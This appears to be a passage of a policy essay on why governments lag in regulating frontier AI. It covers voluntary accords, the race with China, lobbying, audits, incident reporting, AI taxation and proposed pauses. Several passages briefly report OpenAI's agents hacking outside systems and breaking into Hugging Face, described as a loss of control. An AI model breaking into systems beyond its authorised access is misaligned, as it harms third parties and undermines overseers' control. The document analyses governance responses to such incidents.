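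These statements have been consistent for more than a year, which is good evidence of a deliberate policy. Trump has also given a reason that sounds more like inability, telling reporters that the models are so complex that it is very hard for an outsider to get into them. He expects the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch people who misuse the models, but that approach, like a lawsuit, comes only after the harm.

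### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed a one-page accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The companies promised to control what their models can do, give staff the authority to monitor them, hire an independent auditor and have a board committee review the results. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) notes that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to.

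The accord is unenforceable, though it says that over time it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, treated the work as finished.

The government followed up quickly. Its AI task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. That gives it until mid-February 2027. In early December the White House published the first deadlines. Each company should hire its auditor and form a monitoring team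 by December 31, then have minimum internal standards in place by January 31. Each will also aim to hold a board committee review by then.

The accord gives companies three months from signing to hire an auditor, which is much faster than the seven years OSHA took, on average, to set a safety standard. But the accord is fast partly because it skips the slow steps that would make it binding. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could hire an auditor on December 31, receive the report in 2029, and still keep its promise.

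A New York Times investigation published on the day of the signing gives a reason to doubt self-policing. As Basu describes it, OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, some staff saw the danger but couldn't make the company act. An outside auditor might be harder to ignore, though under the accord the auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board.

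Some people support self-regulation on principle. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a blog post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves some questions unanswered.

### Fear of losing a race

Two countries can both prefer to develop AI more slowly and still keep racing. If the United States slows down alone, China may catch up. China is already behind and would fall further back if it were the only one to slow down. Each would accept limits that also bound the other, but neither wants to go first. Even legislators who want rules worry about losing ground. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said Congress could guard against the gravest threats without harming America's ability to stay ahead.

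How far a rule would set American companies back in the race with China depends on how long it delays their models. By some estimates, Chinese models are about 90 days behind American ones. If testing delayed every new American model by 30 days, American companies would still be about 60 days ahead. A six-month pause would put them about 90 days behind. The race is therefore a serious argument against one country pausing for long, but a weak one against requiring companies to report accidents or hire auditors, which need not delay a model at all. Even 30 days could matter, though, if AI were speeding up its own development.

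The American government doesn't always put the race first, since it accepted the delay to cryptography research for security. Kornbluh also complains that the Commerce Department failed to act for a year on the case of Megaspeed, a company suspected of smuggling AI chips to China. If she is right, fear of China didn't make officials hurry even in a case involving China.

European governments worry about falling behind the United States as well, and that was one argument for postponing parts of the EU AI Act.

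An international agreement could get countries out of this trap. On November 9, 2026, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call, along with ten companies and four research or advocacy groups. In the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), the signers promise to build a common framework for testing advanced models, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and follow the safety standards that national authorities set or recognise.

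The United States and China did not sign Macron's Paris Call. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX did not, although all four had joined the White House accord. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the text commits signatories to outside testing only "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

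A president can sign a declaration in an afternoon without asking a legislature, so slow procedure doesn't explain well why some governments haven't signed. But the list of signers doesn't show which governments were invited or why any of them declined, and others can still join. The governments that did sign have little direct power over the leading American and Chinese labs, which is enough to explain why most of them have done little beyond signing.

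### Growth and investment

Trump said at the signing that AI would produce "unbelievable growth". Spending on data centres is already producing some of that growth. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan as much as $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, or more than 2% of the American economy. Many of the chips come from abroad, so not all of that spending adds to American output, but a sudden stop in it would hurt the economy. The building boom has also lifted the stock market and the savings of higher-income Americans.

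A politician who restricts AI to prevent a harm that might never happen would therefore risk losses that voters would notice before the next election. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres on the same day as the accord, despite local opposition. The political risk helps explain that decision, but it explains much less about the refusal to require audits by law. An audit might cost a company a few million dollars, which would hardly affect a $200 billion construction plan.

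### What companies get from Washington

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a small group with a lot at stake often defeats a large group whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a rule would cost one AI company $500 million a year and save 100 million households $10 each. The households would gain $1 billion between them, twice what the company would lose. But the company could sensibly spend $50 million fighting the rule, while few people would write a letter to save $10.

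Large AI companies have good access to the government. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House about a new voluntary framework for the most advanced models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government kept the framework's terms private and that smaller labs were unhappy about it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates of AI regulation asked Trump to publish the framework. A start-up that hasn't seen the rules can't easily follow them, or object if they favor its larger rivals.

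Regulatory capture is harder to show than access. In September, several of the same companies asked for oversight and the president turned them down, so the government wasn't simply doing what the labs asked. The industry is also divided. Nvidia sells more chips when everyone builds faster, while Amodei wants the industry to slow down. The accord seems to have suited all of them, since those who wanted rules could present it as a first step, while the others could argue that nothing more was needed.

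The split also showed up in campaign spending. In August 2025, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched the campaign group Leading the Future with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation. Brockman later signed the White House accord for OpenAI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stronger safeguards. These figures are early contributions, not either side's total spending.

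The industry's campaign spending doesn't seem to have won many races. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis by Transformer, judged that the industry's groups did poorly in the November elections and the pro-safety groups did well. But a campaign group can have influence without winning, because a legislator who has watched a colleague face millions of dollars of hostile advertising may decide to work on a different issue.

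### People who doubt the danger

Some officials may hold back because they think the warnings are wrong, though it is hard to know whether a politician sincerely holds a convenient belief. Trump doesn't appear to doubt that AI will be powerful. He has said that it will eclipse the Industrial Revolution, and he ordered the government to call it "Super Intelligence". But he seems to doubt the need for rules. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ) PRESIDENT", according to The Irish Times' *The vast majority of Americans are hostile to AI* (2026).

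Scholars who don't sell chips offer better evidence that some of the doubt is sincere. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi trace the debate about superintelligence to the science fiction of the 1990s, particularly Vernor Vinge's writing about a coming "Singularity", and call it a scandal that this dream still shapes the debate. An official who agreed could reasonably fund welfare software before defences against runaway machines.

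O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, goes further, arguing that the story serves the companies telling it. If superintelligence is inevitable and only its builders can make it safe, society needs those builders. They can then ask for enormous investment, light regulation and the right to make the important decisions. Meanwhile, a warehouse worker whose every movement is dictated by an algorithm gets less attention. O'Sullivan's examples include Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, which mentioned labour and civil rights but applied its strongest requirements to large and future models.

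Anthropic's share prospectus gives this argument some support. Basu cites Reuters reporting that the prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But companies selling shares must disclose serious risks, and such a warning could frighten investors as easily as impress them.

A warning can also be true even if the company giving it profits from it. Many people who warn about advanced AI don't run AI companies, including most of the economists who called for urgent preparation in July 2026 and Yoshua Bengio, who signed the Paris Call on behalf of the nonprofit LawZero. When O'Sullivan wrote in December 2025, he could still describe the danger as theoretical. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which was a real loss of control, though far from a threat to civilisation.

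Warnings about superintelligence also have not kept legislators from dealing with present harms. Duball notes that American state legislatures have concentrated on chatbots and automated decisions, and the EU banned "nudifier" apps while postponing other parts of its AI Act. Laws may still protect warehouse workers badly, but companies and legislators neglected these workers long before anyone in government discussed superintelligence.

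O'Sullivan's criticism is more convincing about inevitability than about danger. Nobody knows whether superintelligence is inevitable, but believing that it is makes every limit seem pointless. That conclusion suits companies that don't want limits and governments that don't want to impose them.

### When governments move within weeks

Governments have sometimes acted much faster than they have on AI. The bank Lehman Brothers failed on September 15, 2008. The next day, the Federal Reserve used a Depression-era power to agree to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG. The Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to support the banks. The House of Representatives rejected the plan on September 29. Share prices plunged, and the House approved a revised version four days later.

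In March 2020, about $2 trillion of pandemic relief became law two weeks after Trump declared a national emergency. The Senate had passed it 96 to 0. After the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the government ordered American car makers to stop building civilian cars, and they built the last ones about two months later.

In all three cases, the emergency was obvious to voters, who could see banks failing, schools closed or a fleet sunk. Officials also had legal powers or working systems ready to use. In 2020 the tax agency already had many people's bank details, so it could start sending money in April. In 1941 the government had already been ordering aircraft and tanks for more than a year. Most politicians also agreed on the aim, even when they fought over the details, and hardly anyone in 2008 wanted all the banks to close.

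AI doesn't yet meet these conditions. The Hugging Face break-in alarmed experts, but most people's lives went on as before. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment", Senator Mark Warner said of Congress. American officials can restrict exports, but they have no general power to make a company prove that a model is safe before releasing it. People also lack a common aim, since some want AI to slow down, others want to beat China, and many mainly want to keep a data centre out of their town.

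The fast cases were also easier in that governments were spending money or giving orders, which they can do much faster than they can write lasting rules. Congress took until July 2010 to pass its main law to prevent another banking crisis. Regulators didn't finish the rule that stops banks from making speculative trades with their own money until December 2013, more than five years after Lehman failed, even though the crisis had been highly visible.

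Governments can also lose money by acting quickly. The Small Business Administration's inspector general estimated in 2023 that more than $200 billion of pandemic loans to businesses may have gone to fraudsters.

The delays caused by unwillingness and inability can therefore add up. Suppose a government refuses to regulate AI for two years, then changes its mind and needs five years to write and enforce a rule. The rule arrives after seven years, and the government would have saved only two by being willing from the start. A government that doesn't want rules also has little reason to hire the people who could write them quickly. Kornbluh thinks American agencies would struggle under any president, because industry influence and slow procedures have weakened them and the Supreme Court has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' reading of the law.

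### Public opinion and the 2026 elections

In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties' supporters, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. If the US government did what most voters wanted, it would already be trying to slow AI down.

But what people tell a pollster may have little to do with how they vote. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November, and Kornbluh takes the result as a clear demand for the government to step in. Transformer's analysis found that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. That analysis is a better guide than Kornbluh's interpretation because Kornbluh is arguing for new laws.

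The voters who did care about AI may not have been thinking about superintelligence. According to *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. If Congress responds to these voters, it might start with electricity. Before the election, the only AI measure Congress seemed likely to pass was a fairly weak one on power costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

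From January 2027, Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote. They can also hold hearings and subpoena documents. If companies have been telling Congress very little about their unreleased models, subpoenas could change that without any new law. Democrats may find some Republican allies. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI in September, and Thune has been working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

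Trump still runs the executive branch after the elections, and he can veto a bill. Overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. If Democrats had 250 House seats, for example, they would need 40 Republicans to join them. The president also appoints the people who would have to enforce any new law, and his term lasts until January 2029.

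## What could help governments keep up?

By December 2026, American legislators had many more proposals for governing AI than laws. The proposals address different causes of delay, and fixing one may not fix another. Higher pay could help agencies hire engineers, for example, but it won't get a bill through the Senate.

### Laws with deadlines and expiry dates

Kornbluh wants laws to include default rules that take effect if an agency misses a deadline. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984, when it gave the Environmental Protection Agency a series of dates by which to decide how companies must treat each kind of waste before burying it. If the agency missed a date, companies could no longer bury that waste, so even the companies wanted the agency to finish. It issued the last big set of standards in May 1990, when the final deadline fell. The deadlines produced rules on time but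 didn't protect them from lawsuits, and in 1992 a court sent parts of the last set back to the agency.

An AI law could similarly ban the release of new models above a certain size until an agency publishes the tests they must pass. The rule that applies in the meantime has to hurt whoever would otherwise benefit from delay, and companies would benefit if they could keep releasing models until the tests appeared. But legislators may lift such a ban under pressure, much as the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI.

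Expiry dates deal with the opposite danger, that an early rule locks in a mistake. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, warns of this. One of its advisers, Dean Ball, a policy analyst now at OpenAI, has long been wary of detailed early rules.

Expiry dates in laws have a mixed record. Sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The federal ban on assault weapons expired in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. An expiry date makes legislators decide again whether to keep a law, but they can do so without studying the evidence first.

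The Great American AI Act, a proposed federal law, would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It was still a discussion draft in December. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), it could conflict with new Californian rules on testing. If Congress passed it in early 2027, the override would last until early 2030. The AI Futures Project expects AI to automate AI research in 2027, so the override could cover the period when those state laws would matter most.

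### Expert standards and emergency powers

Legislators can also leave technical details to experts. Senator Mark Kelly's framework, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), is modeled on the biosafety levels that specify how laboratories should handle each germ. Scientists can study harmless bacteria on an open bench, but they need sealed suits for Ebola. Under Kelly's plan, federal agencies would set similar levels for AI, each with its own safeguards, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

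The agencies would have six months to publish the levels, far less time than OSHA usually takes to issue a safety standard. There is no agreement yet on good tests for AI, so a standard written in six months would probably be rough. Its flaws would do less harm if the agencies could revise it every few months without a new law.

A law must also define which models it covers. AB 1, a bill introduced in California on December 7, would cover models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). California's current threshold is 10^26. A company can count operations before it starts training, but better training methods make the count a poor guide to danger. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, a model that takes 2 × 10^25 operations today could be followed next year by an equally dangerous one that takes fewer than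 10^25, and the law would not cover it.

Kelly's levels would depend on what a model can do, which avoids this problem but requires reliable tests. A law could use the amount of computing to determine which models need testing, and the test results to determine which safeguards apply.

Emergency orders are faster than any of these rules. A House bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). AB 1 would let California's emergency office issue orders to contain an incident. Neither kind of order could do much about an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

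Such powers could also weaken courts and legislatures. An official who can shut down a dangerous model can also threaten to shut down a chatbot that criticises the president. Declared emergencies also tend to last. In 1979 President Carter declared one over the hostages in Iran, and his successors kept renewing it for more than four decades. A law could make each shutdown order lapse after two weeks unless a judge confirmed it. The government could still act within hours, because the judge would review the order after the shutdown.

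### Finding out what companies know

California has tried mandatory incident reporting. Its 2025 law, SB 53, created a way to report critical safety incidents, protected whistleblowers and required a state department to recommend updates every year (Governor of California, 2025). Industry lobbying weakened the bill before it passed, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

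The law then did badly in its first serious test, because it was unclear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in at Hugging Face. Companies voluntarily disclosed much of what the public knows about recent incidents, according to the *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) from the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan.

California tried to fix this quickly. On September 18, 2026, two years after vetoing tougher safety rules, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new ones (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The state published recommendations two months later, and legislators introduced AB 1, also called the ASSURE Act, less than three weeks after that. The bill would cover incidents like last summer's. It would also shorten the deadline for reporting most incidents from 15 days to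 24 hours, or to one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

A lower threshold could flood officials with trivial reports, but experience in aviation suggests that they could cope if they had enough staff. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system that gives pilots and others some protection from penalties if they report near misses. It now receives around 100,000 reports a year.

Officials can learn little from incident reports about how fast a company is advancing. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes that companies also disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Officials would then routinely get some of the information that METR's team spent 11 weeks gathering at Anthropic.

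In January 2024, the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to require AI companies to report their safety test results to the federal government, according to *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024). The requirement relied on an executive order, which can take effect within months but can be revoked in a day by the next president, as President Trump did a year later.

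Several proposals would write outside checks into law.

| Proposal | Stage in December 2026 | Who would check the models |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Auditors, twice a year, at four leading labs |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline | Government-assigned testers, before release or broad internal use |
| Kelly's framework | Framework | Federal examiners based inside the companies |
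| AB 1 (California) | Bill | State-assigned evaluators based inside the largest developers |

House Democrats rejected the Great American AI Act within hours of its release, although one of its two sponsors is a Democrat, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties and would let states adopt stronger rules, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. It would also add civil penalties and emergency powers. Senator Maria Cantwell's principles, described in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), also include federal testing.

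Three of the four proposals in the table would stop companies from choosing their own examiners, and there is good evidence that this matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors that the factories chose and paid tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. The researchers assigned other auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

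But testing an AI model is harder than measuring smoke, and an examiner who finds a problem still has to get someone to fix it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the supervisors had been too slow to make the bank act. AB 1 would therefore need officials willing to use its emergency powers.

Governments would also need evaluators, who are scarce. In 2026 California passed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. The register doesn't have to be fully running until January 1, 2029 (de Boer, *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*), though Governor Newsom has told agencies to hurry (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).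 Legislators are still learning what evaluators do and what can go wrong with compulsory audits (News From The States, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026).

Licensing and audits can entrench large companies because much of the cost is fixed. If compliance cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.025% of its annualized revenue on it, while a company with $200 million in revenue would spend 10%. AB 1 limits this by applying its strictest rules only to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research. Mowshowitz, who supports the bill, argues that it would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. It probably would relative to small companies, but a rival hoping to catch up would also have to spend more than $100 million a year, and would then face the same rules.

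### Hiring, buying and AI tools

Governments can hire AI specialists quickly when leaders make it a priority. The Biden administration said it had made more than 200 such hires by July 2024, nine months after the president ordered a recruitment drive. But the next administration dismissed many recently hired federal workers in early 2025, including some AI specialists. A more lasting reform is the Chance to Compete Act, which became law in December 2024. It directs agencies to test applicants' skills instead of relying on applicants' ratings of themselves, and lets experts in the field help with the tests. This should help agencies recognise good engineers, but the act doesn't raise the salaries they can offer.

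Agencies could buy AI in small trial stages, as the Defense Department's Maven programme does, and accept one another's security checks. The main objection is that quick purchases leave less time to catch favouritism or a bad contract. An agency could reduce that risk by publishing each trial's results before signing a larger deal. States are also acting. In March 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an order on how the state government buys and adopts AI (Governor of California, 2026).

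Evidence on AI tools for officials is mixed. In a British trial, 20,000 civil servants who used Microsoft's Copilot estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. In a separate evaluation, one department found that staff saved time on some tasks but found no clear evidence that they became more productive. A tool designed for one job may work better. In 2025 British officials tested a program called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The program identified nearly the same themes as human readers.

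These tools for sorting comments are older than the current models, which could probably do more. But sorting comments is only a small part of making a rule, and sorting them with a program makes it easier to overlook an unusual comment that is right.

### Finding new tax revenue

Even modest automation can strain government budgets. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) modelled the 27 EU countries, where governments tax wages more heavily than capital and pay for most health care and education. In their main scenario, machines take over 5% of tasks in private business and 2.5% in public services.

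If governments let public services grow with demand during an AI boom, the deficit before interest payments rises by nearly 1% of national output, even though the economy grows by 12%. If they freeze services at their current level, the deficit falls by 1.5%. Services could grow by 7.3% without making the deficit worse, but people would want them to grow by 11.3%, so a French hospital could have to turn patients away. If foreigners own the new machines, the deficit can rise even with frozen services, because much of the income leaves the country.

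Governments can't solve this for long by raising taxes on wages. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, gives a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most revenue that such taxes can raise, as a share of the economy:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how much less people work when taxes take more of their pay. If ε is 0.5 and capital's share is 40%, taxes on wages can raise at most 46% of national income. If capital's share is 90%, the limit is 9.5%. Total taxes in rich countries average about a third of national income.

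In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) suggest that governments rely first on taxes on consumption. A shareholder who lives entirely on dividends still pays sales tax on a new car. One objection is that these taxes fall harder on poor families, who spend a larger share of their income than rich ones do. A government would have to return some of the money to poor families.

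If AI systems later own and use most resources themselves, even human consumption becomes too small a tax base. For that case, Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing the AI systems to harvesting a forest. If the AI economy is worth $100 and grows by 10% a year, people could take $10 every year and leave it the same size. If they took only 4% a year, it would grow by 6% a year. They would receive less than $10 a year for almost 16 years, but about $23 a year after 30 years. The best rate depends on how patient people are. This approach also assumes that people can still tax the AI systems.

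Other proposals tax AI directly. Companies usually charge for AI by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, so a government could add a tax to each bill. But a token can be part of a final product or a step towards one. The tax works like a sales tax when someone uses AI to plan a holiday, but it makes research more expensive when a company uses AI to design a drug. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) stresses that good AI taxes must tell these two kinds of use apart. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites sceptics who think taxes on automation are hard even to define. Customers could also avoid a token tax by running an open-weight model on their own computers.

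The case for taxing AI may strengthen as AI replaces office workers. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that such a tax is worthwhile once people in cognitive jobs start to consider manual ones, as an accountant might consider becoming a plumber.

Taxing capital would reach the money more directly, but *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that capital can move abroad, so countries often have to cooperate. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, and many now apply it. But in June 2025, the G7 countries agreed to exempt American-owned groups from its main parts, and most of the leading AI companies are American.

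Governments have responded to big economic changes with new taxes before. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, cites the modern income tax and value-added tax as examples, but notes that such responses sometimes came late. The US Supreme Court struck down a federal income tax in 1895, and it took a constitutional amendment in 1913, 18 years later, to bring one back. A similar delay would be very long if wages collapsed within three years.

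### Public shares and public computers

A government could take shares in AI companies instead of taxing their profits. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* describes a proposal by Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz for an equity tax, which AI companies would pay in stock. A 5% stake in a company worth $1.5 trillion would be worth $75 billion, or about $220 for each American. A public fund could hold the shares and pay dividends to everyone. Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue.

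A stake in an AI company could be worth little if competition passed most of the gains to others, so a fund that owned shares in every large company would be safer. Ownership also gives the government a reason to go easy on the companies it regulates. Korinek and Lockwood also assess windfall clauses, in which a company promises to share any extraordinary profits. A clause is easier to agree to because it costs the company nothing today, but a future board might try to escape it.

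A public computing cluster would let universities and government testers use chips without depending on an AI company. SB 53 created a group to plan one, called CalCompute. A $1 billion cluster could help researchers check AI companies' safety claims. But it would cost less than 0.2% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest in 2026, and it couldn't train a competing frontier model.

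### Could governments slow AI down?

These reforms all try to make governments faster, but governments could instead slow AI development. SB 27, another Californian bill from December 7, targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself. It would limit the share of a lab's computing that goes into AI research, set minimum spending on safety and delay the use of new models for research. Mowshowitz says officials might also limit the speed of progress itself.

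A delay would slow the feedback loop. If a lab needs four months to build a new model with help from the last one, it can produce six generations in two years. If it had to wait three months before using each model for research, it would produce only three.

A cap on the share of computing a lab can use for research would be weaker. Suppose a lab uses half its chips for research and a law cuts that to a fifth. If the lab's total computing grows 2.5-fold a year, research will be back to its original amount of computing within a year. Officials would have to keep lowering the cap. An OpenAI employee who writes as Roon likes other parts of SB 27 but worries about this measure. Mowshowitz wouldn't have supported such a bill a year ago because officials might apply it badly, but he now thinks that risk is worth taking.

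Others want a pause or a ban. A California bill, SB 11, would impose a moratorium. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders propose a national ban on recursive self-improvement, according to Kornbluh. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

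Nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce superintelligence, so a ban on building it has to cover something inspectors can measure. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants such a ban, would prohibit training runs that use more than a set amount of computing. Countries would also have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The training limit would also stop a lot of harmless research and delay any medicines or other benefits that more capable AI might bring.

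Verification would be easiest at the largest sites. A big data centre uses as much electricity as a city, satellites can see it, and only a few companies make its chips. It is harder to know what the chips are doing, since they can switch between running models for customers and training a new one. Small sites would also matter more over time. If the computing needed for a dangerous model fell by two-thirds every year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 in four years.

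Voluntary pauses have had little success. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking every lab to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading lab announced a pause. A request from the government can work better. Three American labs paused their cryptography research when the NSA asked, but the NSA can't make the same request of a lab in China. SB 27 could also push research out of California unless other states or Congress adopted similar rules.

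A treaty without inspections might not solve this. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly ran a large germ-weapons programme for years. The best precedent for dealing with countries that don't join a treaty is the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members restricted trade in those chemicals with non-members, which gave them a reason to join, and every UN member eventually did.

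An AI treaty could do the same with advanced chips, as long as the countries that make them took part. But countries that joined the Montreal Protocol gave up a refrigerant they could replace fairly cheaply, while a country that gave up superintelligence might fear losing a war to one that didn't. It would therefore want much stronger proof that the others were complying.
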